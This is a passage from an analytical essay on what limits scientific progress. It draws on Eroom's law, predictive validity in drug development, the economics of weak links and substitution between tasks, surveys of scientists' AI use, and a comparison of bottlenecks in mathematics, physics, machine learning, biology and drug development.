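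Doubling the success rate, by contrast, produces about three approved drugs from the twenty candidates instead of one or two, with the same number of Phase I trials. Trials are the expensive part, so this is a large gain even if the first drug arrives only a little sooner. A health service that wants more drugs should prefer better candidates, though a patient who needs one soon might prefer faster design.

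The figures for twenty candidates at once also depend on the candidates succeeding or failing independently, but twenty molecules aimed at the same wrong target will all fail. Faster design makes that mistake easier to make, because it produces more molecules for the same target.

### Scannell's argument about disease models

Jack Scannell, who studies why drug research has become so expensive, coined the term "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) for the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, chemists became many times faster at making and testing compounds.

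Scannell and his co-authors attribute this to tests becoming worse at predicting what happens in people. Before a trial, a company scores its candidates on a model that stands in for the patient, such as cells in a dish or a mouse with an artificial version of the disease. They define a model's predictive validity as the correlation, across candidates, between a drug's score on the model and its usefulness in humans. A perfect model would have a correlation of 1. CASP's score is close to this because it measures what researchers want to know.

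A small calculation shows why the correlation matters so much. Suppose the usefulness of compounds follows a bell curve, and only the best one in a thousand is good enough to become a drug. A company scores many compounds on a model and develops the one with the highest score. The table gives the chance that this compound is good enough.

| Compounds tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
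| 1,000 | 3% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 15% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing ten times as many compounds. Using a fuller model, Scannell and Bosley similarly find that a change of 0.1, which many in the industry would consider small or undetectable, can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested. The University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass* explains the argument with the metaphor in its title.

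Scannell and Bosley also suggest why models got worse. A good model of a disease leads to good treatments, and companies then lose interest in the disease. For example, bacteria on a plate are an excellent model of an infection, and antibiotics came early. The remaining diseases tend to lack good models. They conclude that how fast people create valid models may be the main constraint on the industry's productivity.

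Much of this is still a hypothesis. Few candidates go through both a disease model and a human trial, so researchers can seldom measure how well a model's results correlate with human outcomes, let alone show that the average correlation has fallen over sixty years. But drug failures show that many models are poor. Du writes in *The Scientist and the Simulator* that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials. The industry's accounting may also hide the problem. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025) argues that the usual way of valuing a drug programme, which discounts future income for time and risk, is insensitive to the quality of the company's decisions at each step.

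If Scannell is right, insight would help most before anyone designs a molecule, in choosing the target and the model. The best evidence that choosing better targets can make a large difference comes from genetics. If people who inherit a variant that weakens a protein get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein may also work against it. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drugs whose targets had this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the start of trials to approval, which is more than the doubling in the table above.

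It took insight to realise that inherited variants are natural experiments, but anyone can now look the variants up, so this step has become a Type 1 skill. It is less clear how to find a good target for a disease with no genetic clue, or how to build a better disease model. AlphaFold doesn't help much with these problems, because nobody has a database of disease models with known correlations to train on.

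### The view that trials, regulation and money set the pace

Other people think that the quality of ideas makes little difference to the speed of drug development, because any drug has to go through years of trials. Rentosertib partly supports this. Xu expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval "under favorable conditions". Each patient takes the drug for 52 weeks, so most of that time goes on other things, such as recruiting 320 patients at 47 centres, analysing the results and waiting for regulators.

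In a 2012 paper, Scannell himself and three colleagues blamed Eroom's law on increasingly cautious regulators, the need for new drugs to beat effective older ones that are often cheap, and companies' tendency to spend too much. Any of these would raise costs even if disease models were still as good as they were in 1950.

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that money and rules can change the pace of drug development. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first of the new vaccines in December. Three measures sped up the work without requiring a better idea about the virus. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped trial phases normally run one after another, and regulators read the data as they came in.

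But the speed also depended on the vaccine being very effective. The Pfizer–BioNTech trial had over 40,000 participants but needed only 170 cases of the disease to reach its result, because 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. A trial of a weaker vaccine would have needed many more cases and taken months longer. In earlier work on related viruses, researchers had also worked out how to stabilise the protein the vaccine imitates.

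In general, a better idea can shorten an attempt to develop a drug as well as raise its chance of success, because more effective drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to (*σ*/*δ*)², where *σ* is how much outcomes vary between patients and *δ* is the drug's average benefit. A drug with twice the benefit therefore needs a quarter of the patients. If the rentosertib trial needed 80 people instead of 320, it would recruit them much sooner. Amodei has similarly argued that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work.

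But a more effective drug would not shorten the 52 weeks. Lung function in this disease declines over months, so researchers need months to see whether a drug slows the decline. Trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks or dementia take longer. Trials could be shorter if researchers had an early measurement with predictive validity, meaning one that reliably predicted the later outcome.

The figures therefore support part of each view. The choice of target and disease model has a very large effect on whether an attempt succeeds and how many drugs a given budget produces, but much less effect on how soon the first drug arrives. If every candidate that entered trials succeeded, the first drug would still take 15 years at current speeds, or 10.5 if design took no time. For example, volunteers first took rentosertib around the start of 2022, after 18 months of early discovery work. If Xu's estimate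 holds, patients outside trials will get it in late 2029 or 2030.

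## What limits the pace of different sciences

In drug development, better targets would lead to many more drugs, but the first of them would still need years of trials. Other sciences also have slow steps, such as growing cells or waiting for telescope time. Economists have a general model of work in which some steps speed up and others don't, and it helps in comparing the sciences.

### The weak-links model

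In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which production depends on many essential tasks. Even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the remaining tasks limit it. Economists call these limiting tasks weak links.

In a simple case there is one scarce task, with productivity *x*, and everything else has productivity *y*. Let *s* be the scarce task's share of the total cost when *x* and *y* are both 1. Output is then:

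*Y* = 1/(*s*/*x* + (1 − *s*)/*y*)

Suppose *s* is 0.1 and the scarce task stays at *x* = 1. If AI makes everything else ten times as productive, output rises to 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, and if a hundred times, to about 9.2. As *y* grows without limit, output approaches 1/0.1 = 10. So a task that accounts for a tenth of the cost limits the total gain to a factor of ten.

Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, in which *s* is the share of a program's running time spent on steps nobody can speed up. It also applies to a scientist who makes one attempt at a time. In the invented case where experiments take 6 weeks in every 10, making all the other work instantaneous would make the scientist only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6).

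The scarce task doesn't matter much at first. While *y* is 1, doubling *x* raises output by only 5%, but once *y* has reached 100, doubling *x* raises it by 85%. An input is rate-limiting if increasing it alone would speed up a field more than increasing any other input alone. Here the scarce task becomes rate-limiting when *y* passes 9. What limits a science can therefore change within a few years as its tools improve.

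### When one kind of work can replace another

The formula above assumes that more of one kind of work makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At *σ* = 0, people need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The formula has *σ* = 0.5. For any *σ* below 1, Jones and Tonetti's result implies that unlimited *y* multiplies output by (1/*s*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). The table shows the effect on output when *s* is 0.1.

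| Productivity of everything else | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 | *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| 100 times | 2.7 | 9.2 | 39 | 63 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | Unlimited |

If tasks substitute for each other easily, the ceiling is very high or disappears. But the columns hardly differ when productivity only doubles, so the modest gains scientists have had from AI so far don't show which column describes science.

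Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3 for the economy as a whole. Studies of how readily firms replace workers with machines mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the value between tasks must be lower. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could easily use computing in place of other inputs, that share should have grown. With *σ* at 0.3, unlimited productivity in all the work a person can do at a computer, roughly a third of the economy, would raise total output by less than a fifth.

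Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 came from giving more tasks to machines. If firms had kept improving their machines but given them no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth would have disappeared. The figure depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti call their "heroic measurement". With an automation rate half as high, their method gives no usable figure. Still, structural biology fits the pattern. Faster computers for analysing X-ray data would have helped a little, but AlphaFold helped far more because it often made the X-ray experiment unnecessary.

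Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti's model, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to economists taking weak links seriously as a limit on growth.

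A bigger problem is that the evidence on *σ* comes from whole industries. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the tasks within research, where the ease of substitution varies a lot. Scannell argues that testing ten times as many compounds makes up for a slightly worse disease model. AI systems have replaced insight with search on some problems that mathematicians had already stated. But no amount of computing can replace the 52 weeks that patients must take rentosertib before researchers can see whether it works.

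### Insight as a task and as a multiplier

Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and "what hypothesis to test". On this view, choosing hypotheses is one of the weak links.

The strong and weak claims about Type 3 skill can both be stated in Jones and Tonetti's model, which assumes that either people or machines can do any given task, each with their own productivity. According to the weak claim, machines can find the hypotheses that now take insight, but with low productivity, so a field can compensate with more computing. According to the strong claim, machines have zero productivity on some discoveries, so people must make those discoveries however cheap computing becomes.

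But insight may act like *Z*, a factor in the model that multiplies the combined output of all the tasks, rather than like a task itself. The hit rate in the model of attempts works the same way.

Figures on how scientists spend their time can show how much a field would gain from speeding up a task, but estimating the gain from more insight requires evidence about hit rates, because better thinking raises the hit rate without taking any less time. People often argue that scarce insight can't be holding science back, since scientists spend most of their time collecting data, repairing instruments, writing code, reading papers and applying for money rather than reasoning abstractly. That argument holds only for faster thinking.

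### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence about the long-run productivity of research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

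"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) uses computer chips as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell about 18-fold. The paper also reports falling research productivity in medicine and in work to raise crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, it estimates a 41-fold fall since the 1930s, or a halving about every 13 years.

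How far productivity has fallen depends partly on what counts as a unit of progress. Bloom and his colleagues count each percentage point of growth as the same amount of output. But a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than a doubling in 1971, so productivity measured in transistors would have risen. Eroom's law avoids this problem because it counts new drugs per dollar, which also fell for decades.

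If ideas are getting harder to find, the hit rate is falling for everyone, including the most talented. A field then needs more attempts for each discovery, or more people on each attempt. More insight would help, but only temporarily. Doubling everyone's hit rate once would make up for about 13 years of decline.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) offer another explanation for part of the fall. They argue that research expanded so much that it had to recruit less able people, which lowered average researcher ability "by between 37% and 53%" (quoted in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*).

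Suppose a field has 100 researchers with an ability of 1 each, and then hires 900 more with half that ability. If progress is proportional to total ability, ten times as many researchers make only 5.5 times as much progress. Research productivity falls by 45% because average ability has fallen from 1 to 0.55, even though ideas are no harder to find.

Ekerdt and Wu's finding is evidence that talent is scarce, since a field that could hire as many excellent people as it liked would not see its average fall. But it explains only part of the decline in productivity. A drop of 37% to 53% in average ability cuts productivity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, much less than 18 or 41, although the comparison is rough because the studies use different methods. The finding also doesn't mean that fields have fewer excellent researchers than before, since the original 100 in the example are all still there.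 And the estimate treats ability as a single quantity, which could consist of Type 1 and Type 2 skill as easily as insight.

The Noahpinion article argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, because companies can run as many agents as their chips and data centres allow. More agents would add to the total, but those with the skill of an average researcher would be like the 900 new recruits, and only agents as skilled as the best researchers would raise the average. Both kinds would do only the part of research that happens on a computer, and the weak links would remain.

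### What scientists say about their own work

The Google study by Codreanu and colleagues, which found the growing backlog of untested hypotheses, drew on a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the researchers surveyed use AI every day, and on average they said it saves them just under 7 hours a week.

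They put most of the saved time back into research. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), nearly 30% goes into producing more, about a fifth into running experiments and collecting data, and about a fifth into harder questions.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments, in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. When asked what limits their work now, scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection, but only 24% gave this answer overall, and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Most named something else, so experiments are not the main limit on science as a whole.

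According to Sina, researchers in many fields spend nearly 8 hours a week on experiments and data collection. In a 48-hour week that is about a sixth of their time, so even if all their other work were instantaneous, they would be at most about six times faster. The limit is probably lower in biology, because the 8 hours don't include the time cells spend growing while the biologist does other work.

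Checking AI's output also takes time. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is about an hour and three-quarters of a 7-hour saving. The share was highest in health and the life sciences, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Unlike a mathematician, who can check a proof with Lean, a biologist often has to run an experiment to check a model's answer, such as making and testing a protein it proposed.

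These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells the kind of tool that the survey asks about. Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent users of AI may be over-represented. Codreanu told Gamble that his team did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

Whether a backlog of untested hypotheses is good news depends on their quality. Sina gives the example of a group that used to propose 10 promising candidates a month and could test 8. With AI it proposes 100 but can test only 10. If one candidate in ten is right, a group choosing at random would have found 0.8 right answers a month on average before AI, and a group with perfect judgement would have found 1. With AI, the first group finds 1 on average and the second finds 10. Perfect judgement used to increase the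 number of right answers by 25%, and now it multiplies the number by ten.

If the 90 extra candidates are all wrong, the perfect judge still finds 1 correct candidate, but the random picker finds only 0.1 on average, an eighth of what the group found before it had AI. So a backlog can grow even when research taste is scarce. Taste matters most when ideas are much easier to generate than to test.

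AI may also help scientists choose what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a small trial in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. He picked two based on his reading and decades of experience, and Google's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. If the five drugs were all different and exactly two worked, chance alone would put both on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time. Google DeepMind also chose which trial to describe. It would take a few dozen comparisons like this to show whether the system chooses better than an expert.

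More than 60% of scientists surveyed said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. But nearly half said it pushes them towards safer, more incremental projects, and fewer than 30% said it makes them more willing to take on risky ones, according to Sina. AI works best where data are plentiful and results are easy to check, so projects in those areas now look more attractive. If scientists follow that incentive, they may make more discoveries of the kind AI can help with, while fewer of them look for other kinds.

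### If scientific thought became abundant

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, starts from the end of this process. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and asks what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task one can do with a computer. He calls the result a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses, software and analysis become abundant and four other things stay scarce:

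- selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve resources
- physical access to instruments, materials and observations
- validation, or working out which claims the evidence supports
- institutional choice, meaning that somebody with authority decides what to do and answers for the outcome

He illustrates this with an invented search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme chooses six to make but has instrument time to measure only two. Doubling the proposals would change almost nothing, while a second instrument might double the number of measurements.

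DeBardeleben expects the change to come first in fields where people can do everything on a computer, and his example comes from the study of networks. Mathematicians look for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart. A public table lists the best known answers for 126 combinations of these two numbers. Between January and 7 October 2026, people replaced 192 records, affecting 80 of the combinations. He says the historical record is incomplete and does not prove that AI caused the surge.

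He also raises the objection that selection and validation involve reasoning, so abundant reasoning should make them easier too. He answers that reasoning can't replace measurements that nobody has made, or the authority and public legitimacy that only institutions can supply.

That answer works well for physical access and authority but less well for selection. An AI that was better than people at nearly every task on a computer would also be better at judging which hypotheses are likely to be right, which includes whatever Type 3 skill people have. That would leave only a choice of values, such as whether an urgent practical result matters more than a surprising one. DeBardeleben assumes that machines have insight and shows that they would still have to wait for experiments, so the paper does not show that insight is unimportant.

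Some evidence in his paper suggests that an AI system's repeated attempts are not yet close to independent. He cites a system by Pal and colleagues that generated hypotheses by linking concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it any further from where it started, although it kept finding new links between them. More computing was giving it more combinations of much the same ideas.

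Existing data may also contain more discoveries than DeBardeleben's emphasis on new measurements suggests. Joseph Black found the law of specific heat in experiments that were at least 25 years old. Dnews' *Η AI φτιάχνει χάρτη για τα προβλήματα* reports that Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory and two colleagues, one of them at OpenAI, have begun a catalogue of problems that they think AI could solve with existing data. The first four are in physics. The organisers estimate that solving them would take between 1 and 10 billion tokens, or up to about a billion hours of supercomputing, and they want solutions within 6 to 12 months. Success would mean that ideas or computing power, not data, had limited progress on those problems, but failure could be due to a lack of any of the three.

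Type 2 skill may also become less scarce. Google DeepMind's discussion describes agent "skills", which are often simple text files that tell an agent how to do a particular task. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, has written parts of her research process into such files. This works for know-how that people can put into words when asked, but it is unlikely to capture the kind of skill needed to spot the leaking gasket.

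### Comparing the fields

Laboratories are trying to remove the physical limit by automating experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories still mostly do certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Work with proteins is easier. Sina reports that America's National Science Foundation has given Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory that plans to make and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. If it succeeds, protein design will have one of the fastest tests in biology, but studies of ageing in mice will still have to wait for the mice to age.

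Machine learning has a similar split between small and full-scale experiments, so the table lists them separately. It also has separate entries for the parts of theoretical physics that need observations and for the calculations that a computer can check.

In the table, M marks a measured or recorded figure, and J marks a judgement or rule of thumb. Every entry in the last column is a judgement. The Google survey comes closest to measuring what limits each field, but it records scientists' opinions and groups many fields together. The lengths of attempts are not strictly comparable, since an AI's attempt at a mathematical problem may include hundreds of abandoned ideas, while a drug trial tests one.

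| Field | Length of an attempt | Attempts in parallel | Checking a result | What seems to limit the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated problems | 5 to 20 hours for successful AI attempts on two Erdős problems (M) | About 4,000 problems in one evaluation (M) | Cheap with Lean, but only about 42% of OpenAI's main October results had Lean proofs (M) | New problems worth solving, and people's time to understand the answers (J) |
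| Theoretical physics, calculations | Days to months (J) | As many as computing allows (J) | Fairly cheap (J) | Computing and technique (J) |
| Theoretical physics, new theories | Years (J) | Many candidate theories already exist (J) | Often impossible without new observations (J) | Observations for quantum gravity and dark matter, ideas for the energy of empty space (J) |
| Machine learning, small models | About 30 minutes (M) | Five agents, about 150 methods per problem (M) | Cheap, by benchmark (J) | Benchmarks that measure the right thing (J) |
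| Machine learning, large models | Days or weeks (J) | Few, because chips are scarce (J) | Expensive, because it takes a full run (J) | Computing power, and taste in using it (J) |
| Laboratory biology | Up to a week to clone DNA, months for animal experiments (J) | Many proteins or cell cultures, far fewer animals (J) | Expensive, because the check is another experiment (J) | Experiments, and the choice of which to run (J) |
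| Drug development | 10.5 years of trials and review (M), after 4 to 5 years of early work (J) | As many as companies can pay for (J) | Very expensive, with about 7.9% of candidates that enter trials reaching the market (M) | Targets and disease models for the number of drugs, trials for the date of the first (J) |
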